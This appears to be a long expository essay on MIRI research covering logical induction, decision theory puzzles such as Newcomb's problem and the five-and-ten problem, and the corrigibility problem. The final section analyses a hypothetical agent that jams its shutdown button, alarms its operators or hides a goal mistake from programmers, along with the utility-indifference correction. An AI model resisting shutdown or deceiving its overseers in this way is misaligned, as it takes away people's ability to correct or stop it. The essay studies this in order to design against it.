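Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 by day 9. On day 10 its ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10. By day 100 it is $50 ahead, and its profit grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

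The general definition also has to value shares in unsettled sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues define a "world" as any assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day *n* if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published by then. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are a trader's orders, including the cash it pays or receives, its holdings after day *n* are worth *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) in world *W*. The definition considers these values together, for every day *n* and every world plausible on that day.

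- A trader exploits the market if this set of values is bounded below but not bounded above.
- A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

Under this definition, a trader can profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, in every plausible world at least one set of shares is worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market.

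The criterion weakens an old test of rationality. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's beliefs should not be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't, so only someone who knows all of logic is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only against bookmakers with limited computing time, and they allow those bookmakers to win a bounded amount of money.

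### How to set the prices

The prices depend on what the traders will do, which in turn depends on the prices. A small example shows how to resolve this circularity. Let φ be the sentence "this program prints 0 when given the number 7", and suppose φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 50 cents. One trader uses no information about what the program does, only the fact that exactly one of the two shares will pay out. If the prices add up to less than $1, it buys half a share of each sentence for every dollar of the shortfall. If they add up to more than $1, it sells by the same rule.

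| | First prices | Adjusted prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price of φ | 30 cents | 40 cents |
| Price of "not φ" | 50 cents | 60 cents |
| Cost of one share of each | 80 cents | $1 |
| Shares of each that the trader buys | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trader's certain profit per day | 2 cents | 0 |

At the first prices, the trader pays 8 cents a day for shares that are certain to bring in 10 cents. The adjustment rule adds to each price the number of shares the trader wants to buy, or subtracts the number it wants to sell, and keeps every price between $0 and $1. Here each price rises by 10 cents. At the new prices the trader buys nothing, so the rule leaves them unchanged, which makes them a fixed point. Prices of 30 and 70 cents would also be a fixed point, since this trader's trades depend only on the total. Traders that use information about the program would narrow down the prices further.

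Repeating the adjustment does not always work, because the prices can overshoot and swing back and forth. The general proof instead uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The possible prices of three sentences form an ordinary cube, and those of *k* sentences form a *k*-dimensional one. The adjustment rule is continuous because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices, so a fixed point exists. At that point, a trader would buy only shares that already cost $1 and sell only shares that already cost nothing, and neither trade can make a profit.

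The full algorithm has to deal with every efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many.

1. It lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping a program that runs over its limit.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
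3. It combines the copies into one large trader, the "trading firm". The copy of trader number *k* with budget *b* gets a weight of 2 to the power of −(*k* + *b*), and only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*.
4. It searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2 to the power of −*n* dollars that day, in any world. A suitable list always exists close to the fixed point.

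The firm's total gains stay below $1, so it does not exploit the market. But if any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader and its other members can lose at most $2 in total. So no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derived many properties from this one criterion, mostly by assuming that the prices lack a given property and then describing a trader who would get rich.

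The price of every sentence converges, because if it kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing back above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever while never holding more than one share. A similar argument shows that the limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense.

Logical induction's advance over Demski's method, which already had a coherent limit, was in how its probabilities behave before the limit. For example, a program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although PA has no general proof of this, and take vastly longer on each successive input. The claim for any particular input is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program. In this case, a logical inductor's probability for the *n*th claim, measured on day *n*, approaches 1 as *n* grows, however long the *n*th run would take. If the price kept falling short of $1, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof,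 collect the money and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

The inductor also assigns reasonable probabilities to claims about digits of π that have not yet been computed. Let the *n*th claim be that the digit in position Ack(*n*, *n*) is a 7, where Ack is Ackermann's function. If no efficient method can predict these digits, the inductor's probability for the *n*th claim on day *n* approaches 10% as *n* grows. Its probability for each claim later goes to 0 or 1 as the claim is proved or disproved. The inductor can also learn how claims are related before any proof shows which are true. If exactly three of every seven claims on a list are true, the sum of its probabilities for successive groups of seven approaches 3.

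Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, and their limiting probabilities stay strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell towards zero, a trader with $1 could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, a third for 12.5 cents, and so on. It would accumulate unlimited shares for its dollar, and no theorem would ever rule out the worlds where they pay. The statement that PA is consistent is one of these sentences. A logical inductor based on PA never becomes certain of it, but it learns to assign high probability to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to any length that a computable function can specify.

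Because programs can describe the market itself, some sentences refer to their own price. One example is "my price on day *n* will be below 80 cents". Traders' orders change gradually with the price, so a stable price exists, and it approaches 80 cents as *n* grows. If traders could switch suddenly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would be stable. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

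The result on self-trust, an agent's justified confidence in the conclusions of its later self, bears most directly on the problem of successors. In rough form it reads:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > *p*) is at least about *p*.

Even if an inductor now thinks φ is unlikely, its probability for φ, conditional on later giving φ more than 95%, is at least about 95%. Löb's theorem rules out a comparable general trust for agents that rely on proof. The exact result replaces the sharp condition "greater than *p*" with a gradual one, because the sharp version is false. For example, let φ be "my later probability for φ will be below 50%". If the later probability turns out to be 50% or more, φ is false, so the inductor is right to disagree with its later self.

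This was progress on a problem that several earlier proposals had failed to solve. But the result concerns only an inductor's own later beliefs. It does not show that a successor built differently deserves trust, or that the inductor will later act well on its beliefs.

### What the result does not provide

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that various writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Their algorithm has the first 12. The 13th is Gaifman's demand about general laws, which no method with the other properties could meet. The algorithm lacks the next two, efficiency and the ability to direct its own thinking. They considered the last two unclear: giving sensible answers to questions about impossible situations, and giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

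The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and Garrabrant and colleagues never intended anyone to use it. It finds prices by trying one list after another, for a growing number of simulated traders. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run, although practical methods that combine the forecasts of many models use the same basic idea of giving more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that a few simple traders and an approximate search for stable prices might work in a limited field, but left this as an open empirical question.

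The guarantees are also about the long run. A logical inductor learns any pattern that can be listed efficiently, but it may take any finite amount of time to start. Better engineering cannot supply a general deadline. If a computable function gave a date by which each theorem's price must be close to $1, a program could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether the sentence's price was still too low after that date. No program can decide this. Even a terrible mistake, such as setting every price to zero on day 23, would not stop the market from counting as a logical inductor.

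The inductor doesn't act, and it cannot prioritize the questions that matter for a decision. An agent comparing its options also needs to know what would follow from an action it won't take. Once the inductor learns that the agent won't take the action, its probability for that action approaches zero, and none of the theorems guarantee that its beliefs about the consequences make sense.

### How the idea arose

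Garrabrant began thinking about the problem in 2013, before he had any contact with MIRI. His first proposal was to look for sets of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 and adjust the probabilities until they did. In December he described it to Demski, whom he knew only as a clever person from a local meetup for readers of the website LessWrong. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem. The two started a local research group in April 2014 and tried to prove that the proposal worked. They gave it up when they found that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B.

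They visited MIRI in August 2014 and discussed giving a late digit of π a probability of one in ten, which soon led to the Benford test. For about six months the group found nothing that passed the test. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that did, though he considered it ugly. He became a MIRI contractor and set out to combine that algorithm's strengths with a coherent limit. Over the following months he defined a stronger kind of coherence to aim for, and Benya Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method achieved it. In November Garrabrant found a cleaner way to pass the Benford test, using a machine learning technique in which experts may decline to predict on some days. He joined MIRI full time in December, and in January 2016 he solved a harder version of the test using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose.

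One day in February 2016, Garrabrant noticed that the two goals were special cases of one condition. A gambler with limited money who sees the market's probabilities each day and can bet whenever they like should not be able to win an unlimited amount. If a market fails the Benford test or has an incoherent limit, some gambler can beat it. Taylor was the first to point out that continuity could make the prices stable, much as it does for reflective oracles. By the end of that day, she and Garrabrant had shown that there is a market no continuous gambler can beat, and that it meets both goals. The team spent the next six months tidying up the theory. They did not need a better algorithm, because the first one already had nearly all the properties in the paper they published in September.

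The final step appears to have been stalled until one idea resolved it. Garrabrant had been trying to combine the two methods for roughly ten months. Once he had the right condition, the core of the proof took less than a day, and a dozen other results followed from it. Steady work by a larger team would not normally produce this pattern.

But it is hard to see how anyone at MIRI could have had the same idea in 2013. It meant seeing what two goals had in common, and one of those goals did not exist until the second half of 2014. The continuity argument came from work on reflective oracles that appeared in 2015. The failures also helped by showing which properties were hard to achieve together. Other ingredients were much older. Hacking had called for a weaker Dutch book test in 1967, and Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had designed a learning algorithm around a betting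 market in 2012, but nobody had applied them to every sentence of a logical language.

Most plausibly, the field lacked an idea, and about 18 months of work on well-chosen test problems put someone in a position to have it. The field's small size may also have mattered. Two of the very few people interested in the question happened to live near each other, and progress would have depended less on such luck if more people had been working on it. Most of this history comes from Garrabrant's memory, and people tend to remember the moment of discovery better than the slow work before it.

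### Work that uses logical induction

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) restated the criterion and the existence theorem, and still called the result a "partial solution". Sam Eisenstat later did most of the work on a proof about an unpublished variant, whose looser criterion accepts more kinds of belief as rational. Demski and colleagues' 2025 work on trust also draws on logical induction.

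Mathematicians outside MIRI were still citing the result ten years after it appeared. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites it alongside the original papers on those oracles. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recommends it for a problem with FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. FairBot either finds a proof within its limits or does not, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. A logical inductor can supply that confidence by assigning a probability to the sentence "my opponent will cooperate".

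This is a natural use of the theory, but its guarantees cover long sequences of similar sentences, and the agent may meet this opponent only once. The agent would also need a rule for turning a probability of, say, 70% into a choice.

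## Decision theory and reasoning about actions not taken

An agent choosing between options has to work out what would happen under each, although it will take only one. An agent that can read its own program may already know which option it will take, and MIRI's researchers never found a general method for reasoning about the options it won't take. Philosophers had been arguing about a related puzzle since 1969.

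### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who predicts such choices correctly 99% of the time, has put the million in B only if she expected the agent to take only B. She has already left, and the contents of B can no longer change.

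The two leading theories of rational choice disagree here. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Taking only B would be excellent news, because it would mean that B is probably full:

- Only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The choice has no effect on B, so the agent uses the same probability *p* that B is full in both calculations:

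- Only B: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever *p* is. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so agents who use causal decision theory usually get only $1,000.

Evidential decision theory does worse in the smoking lesion problem, which imagines that smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The theory advises against smoking because choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) wanted a single rule that recommends both taking only box B in Newcomb's problem and smoking in this one.

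### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Eight years earlier, Wei Dai had posted a theory of this kind on LessWrong. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), he treated the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that may run the agent's program in several places. The agent's output then affects every place where its program runs, including a simulation inside a predictor's computer. It also affects any other program that always gives the same output.

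A revised version chooses a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

The sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world. *U*(*E*) is the value of a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent assigns to that history, supposing it follows policy *f*. In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the same thing whatever box B contains, so it has only two policies to compare. Taking only B has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000, so the agent takes only B.

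Policies matter more if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills B only if she expects the agent to leave A behind on seeing that B is full. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking everything, since the agent can see the million. Dai's theory compares policies by the beliefs that the agent had before it looked:

- Take only B if it is full, and both boxes if B is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
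- Take both boxes in either case: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is named for this refusal to revise the standard of judgement after an observation. The refusal can leave an agent worse off, as in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100, so a policy of paying is worth an average of $5,050 and a policy of refusing is worth $100. An updateless agent therefore hands over its $100 even after the coin has landed heads, when the agent has nothing left to gain.

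Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks which output of its own decision function would have the best results. They compare the agent and a predictor of its behavior to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, their answers will match. Similarly, the predictor's model of the agent computes the same function as the agent.

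The formal version uses Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A causal decision theorist changes the variable for the agent's action and recalculates everything downstream of it. The prediction is not downstream of the action, so it stays fixed. FDT instead changes the variable for the output of the decision function, which is upstream of both the action and the prediction. This again gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. The lesion is not downstream of the decision function, so an FDT agent smokes.

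| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Transparent boxes, both full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Take both | Smoke | Take both |
| Evidential | Take only B | Abstain | Take both |
| Functional | Take only B | Smoke | Take only B |

Neither Dai's theory nor FDT explains how an agent should work out the consequences of each possible output. Dai gave his agent a "mathematical intuition" subroutine to estimate them, and said that how to build one was an open problem. Yudkowsky and Soares assumed that somebody gives the agent a correct diagram. Both agents need logical counterfactuals, which state what would follow if the agent's algorithm gave an output that it does not give. The output of a deterministic algorithm is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336.

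Yudkowsky and Soares said that functional decision theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory was that it lacked a good account of how to reason about actions not taken. They thought the difficulty was technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may be false.

### How an agent proves its way to the worse option

The five-and-ten problem, a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, shows how such reasoning can fail. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that decides by searching for proofs of statements about itself of the form "if I take the five I get *x* dollars, and if I take the ten I get *y* dollars", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

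This can fail even though the agent always gets exactly the bill it takes. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will take the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In formal logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
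4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can follow this argument by reading the agent's code, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also stops an agent from trusting its successor's proofs, the system proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and P is true. But it is only vacuously true that the agent would get nothing from the ten, because the agent never takes the ten, and it never does so because it has proved P. A longer search does not help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

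Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making the five the result of a successful search and the ten the default. An agent could instead search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that gives a payoff for each bill. It then takes the ten, because the proof of the correct payoffs is very short. But if the payoffs come from a complicated program that is hard to predict, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

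### Repairs

The problem largely remains even if no agent is ever certain what it will do. If an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same proof can still go through under the assumption that it does.

Another repair is the chicken rule. In the version for this case, given in a comment under *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an agent that proves it will take the five immediately takes the ten. If P were provable, the agent could also prove that it takes the five, and the rule would make it take the ten instead. So if the agent's formal system proves only truths, P is not provable. The rule works for agents that can prove what each action leads to, but most agents can't and have to generalise from experience.

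*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows the same failure in an agent that learns. This agent uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it would gain by taking each bill. Suppose one trader holds most of the market's money and bets that the agent would gain nothing by taking the ten, with the bet void if the agent doesn't take it. The agent relies on the resulting price and takes the five, so the trader keeps its money and makes the same bet the next day.

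Exploration is the learning agent's counterpart to the chicken rule. The agent occasionally takes each action at random, so the trader loses money and the agent learns what the ten is worth. Garrabrant pointed out that a random action could be disastrous, but he was more worried that an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A random theft might benefit the applicant, since the interviewer cannot foresee it or may forgive it as an anomaly, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job. An agent that learned about theft only from its random thefts would draw the wrong conclusion about stealing as a policy.

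Other researchers looked for a feature that separates legitimate proofs from spurious ones. Proof length seemed promising, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this criterion picks the wrong statement. *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* starts from the premise that an agent should not infer an action's value from the fact that it chose the action. This handles the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, but it is close to causal decision theory, which does badly in problems involving predictors.

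Updateless agents have a further problem with facts they have calculated, though Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to illustrate the advantage of being updateless. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows every low card, Bob can tell when she has a high one, so she loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. An updateless Alice follows the policy with the lower average loss, so she hides even a low card.

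Alice can do this because she knew the odds before the deal. If the card instead depended on a digit of π that she had calculated and Bob had not, she would have to judge her policy by her beliefs from before the calculation. A logical inductor's early beliefs are too arbitrary for that.

### What philosophers made of it

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), the best-known academic paper on FDT, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal. In the title story, Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death works from a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. The man can stay or spend an exhausting night fleeing to Aleppo. As Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, causal decision theory gives no stable recommendation, because the surer the man is that he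 will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. FDT recommends staying, because the book will probably match his decision either way and staying spares him the exhausting night.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear and often wrong about the theories it criticised. He also thought FDT was false, though he did not regard that as grounds for rejection.

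Schwarz described a person who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz objected that this person is already being blackmailed, so it is too late to avoid it. In another of his cases, a man knows that having children will make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist.

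FDT's defenders argue that its followers get richer on average. Schwarz granted that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT, but said this depends on their surroundings and on how one measures success. Someone who wants an agent that resists blackmail could instead build one that follows causal decision theory and has a vengeful streak.

His technical objection was about impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then supposing, falsely, that FDT recommends two boxes implies that B is empty, that B is full, and that B contains a round square. This is very close to the five-and-ten problem, where the agent accepts an absurd consequence because it follows from a false supposition.

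The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gave a harsher example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Left sets off a bomb that will burn the agent to death, while taking Right, which is empty, costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, left a note saying she put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. The agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor. FDT recommends taking Left. MacAskill thought any acceptable theory must choose the better outcome when nothing is uncertain, which FDT fails to do here.

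He also doubted that the theory has definite implications. A predictor might rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She would not be running anyone's algorithm, so FDT would presumably recommend taking both boxes, although most of the intuitive case for taking one seems unchanged. Whether two systems run the same algorithm may also depend on who is interpreting them. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. The two machines do the same sum if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means "negative".

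Abram Demski replied in the comments that FDT was partly an umbrella term, and that UDT has a clear standard of success, the expected value of a policy according to the agent's initial beliefs. An agent with a policy of taking Left pays nothing and dies only if the predictor errs, while an agent with a policy of taking Right always pays $100. By UDT's standard, Left is therefore better for anyone who would not pay 10²⁶ dollars to avoid the death. Demski argued that whoever describes a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it, and should judge the agents on how they do in that whole setup. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) makes the related argument that a good choice can make a bad situation impossible. Schwarz had already answered a similar point from a reader by saying that the predictors in his examples are fallible, so an FDT agent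 can end up in these situations.

MIRI also replied that MacAskill's principle forbids some good bets. Suppose a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which a player wins two dollars or loses one, but she pays winners only if she predicts that they would have paid had they lost. Someone who has lost is certain to be richer by keeping the money, so an agent that follows the principle would refuse to pay, and therefore can never collect when it wins.

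Demski conceded that his standard does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic. But he pointed out that uncertainty about logic is a problem for other theories too. A computer program that follows evidential decision theory and can prove what it will do has the same trouble with the ten-dollar bill.

Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, considered the impossible suppositions a less serious problem. Most people do not know what algorithm they use, so they can suppose that it recommends one box without supposing anything impossible. The problem arises only for an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs, which is rare in people but may be normal for an AI system that can read its own code. Even then, he thought, philosophers have several workable accounts of impossible suppositions, though which is best remains open.

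These exchanges changed few minds. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) includes FDT among theories with "flaws, whatever they may be", and Levinstein co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* was still defending FDT against the bomb case in 2025. In June 2026, a commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) asked why a thought experiment should let an agent bind itself by deciding to follow FDT, but not in any other way.

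### Dai's list of puzzles

In 2023 Dai argued that UDT had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised. He suggested that MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting UDT that way instead of as a clear advance. He soon added that this criticism was probably unfair, since he had not objected when MIRI sent him drafts, and UDT had at first seemed to solve several problems at once.

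Dai listed seven problems, most of which he considered wide open. One was how to define logical counterfactuals. Another was that people seem to care about themselves in particular, while UDT requires values that don't depend on which copy of itself an agent turns out to be. People also lack access to their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about which other agents decide as they do.

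One of the puzzles challenges the claim that UDT agents do better. In a population of mostly UDT agents and a few causal decision theorists, nobody can tell which are which, and random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The UDT agents cooperate because each is probably playing another UDT agent. The causal decision theorists defect and get higher payoffs, so they have no reason to switch to UDT.

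One reader thought this did not count against UDT, since it is always an advantage when others wrongly believe that you will act as they do. Vanessa Kosoy thought that progress on two questions in her research would resolve the whole list. She works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that cannot fully model their world. In a three-player version of the game, she expected agents of her design to reach an outcome where no player could do better without another doing worse. While working out the details, she found that some of her claims were wrong and that sufficiently different agents might all defect. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) instead treats these theories as ways of cooperating with one's past self. That may make the bomb case less strange, but it does not explain how to determine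 what would happen if an agent took the ten.

### A missing idea or an ill-posed question

A shortage of researchers does not convincingly explain this record. Few people worked on the subject full time, but MIRI's staff, LessWrong contributors and academic philosophers made many attempts over more than a decade, and most of the repairs they proposed failed for reasons critics could state exactly. More researchers would probably have found more repairs of the same kind. It is harder to tell whether researchers were missing an idea or asking a question that has no answer.

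If an idea is missing, people should be able to recognise a right answer before they have a theory that produces it. This is true of the five-and-ten problem, where everyone agrees that the agent should take the ten and that its belief about the ten is absurd. Logical uncertainty was similar before 2016, with agreed test cases but no method that passed them all. A successful theory of logical counterfactuals would handle the agreed cases and also give sensible answers in cases that nobody had used to design it. Researchers who started from proofs, probabilities or causal diagrams would also tend to arrive at the same answers.

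If the question is ill-posed, careful definitions will keep leading to different answers, with nothing to decide between them. The bomb case seems to be an example. Both sides agree about the boxes, the note and the predictor's error rate, but they disagree about whether to judge the choice by the agent's beliefs before or after it reads the note. No further fact about the boxes could settle that. MacAskill suggested judging acts and agents separately, so that taking Right could be the correct act even if the best kind of agent to build would take Left. If that is correct, part of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one.

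Demski and Garrabrant considered the possibility that no correct counterfactuals exist. Someone who writes down a decision problem does so from outside it and divides the world into an agent and everything else, but an agent inside the world doesn't start with that division. They did not think this resolved the problem, because people do manage to choose $10 over $5.

One way to tell whether the field was missing an idea or asking an ill-posed question would be to look for an agent design that takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem and also does well against predictors, without being told which parts of the world count as copies of itself. Finding such a design would show that the field was missing an idea. The question was probably ill-posed if every design needed a person to specify what counts as a copy, and equally reasonable specifications led to different choices.

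## Designing an agent that accepts shutdown and correction

A sound theory of choice would not make an agent safe to correct. An agent that judges its options well will notice that some of them would stop people from switching it off, and most goals give it a reason to choose one of those options. In October 2014, MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, released a paper that turned this into a mathematical problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the work as the start of a new problem area, corrigibility.

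### Why a goal gives a reason to resist

Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. Today it will make ten if it keeps running and none if its operators press its shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that they will press it. It could jam the button, which would take the time it needs to make one paperclip but cut the chance of a shutdown to 10%.

- Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 = 5 paperclips on average
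- Jam the button: 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 paperclips on average

An agent built to make paperclips jams its shutdown button even if it has no survival instinct, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Likewise, if it learns that its programmers meant it to make staples, it has a reason to hide the mistake from them, because it still judges any change to its goal by the number of paperclips that would result.

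Some philosophers think this argument proves less than its proponents think. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most goals in certain settings. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from a fact about most possible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have many goals at once, and that respect for people's wishes could be one of them. Both are fair objections to treating resistance as inevitable. But people most need a shutdown button when an agent's goals have turned out wrong, and in that case they can't rely on it to respect their wishes.

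### Two goals joined by a button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown or correction, rather than one that wants to resist and can't. They therefore rejected penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. A penalty would only lead the agent to look for ways to influence its programmers that fall outside the definition of deception. They compared adding penalties to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

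They studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction. Their agent acts once, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. The programmers supply two utility functions, which are numerical measures of how good an outcome is. U_N describes the agent's normal task and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down safely. The problem is to combine them into a single function that meets five requirements:

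1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds successors and helper programs only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues U_N.

The obvious method is to score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. The agent's choice then depends on how many points a shutdown is worth. Suppose the paperclip agent has a third option, which is to alarm its operators. This also leaves it with one fewer paperclip and raises the chance of a press to 90%. The table shows the agent's expected score for each option.

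| | Leave the button alone | Jam it | Alarm the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if nobody presses | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of a press | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Score if a shutdown is worth 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| Score if a shutdown is worth 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Score if a shutdown is worth 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| Score with the correction term | **10** | 9 | 9 |

The agent behaves well only if a shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 points, and the range shrinks towards 10 as the agent gives up less by interfering. The right value also changes as the agent learns. If it finds a way to make 100 paperclips, a shutdown worth 10 points is far too little, and it goes back to jamming the button.

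Soares and colleagues therefore used a technique of Armstrong's called utility indifference, which adjusts the value of a shutdown automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent's score is U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N, given *a* and no press] − E[U_S, given *a* and a press]

Here E is expected value. Suppose U_S gives 1 point for shutting down. If the agent leaves the button alone, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent scores 1 + 9 = 10 if someone presses the button and 10 if nobody does. If it uses either kind of interference, it scores 9 in both cases. The chance of a press no longer affects the total, so the agent won't give up even one paperclip to change it. After a press, the correction is fixed, so the agent can do no better than shut down.

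### Where indifference fails

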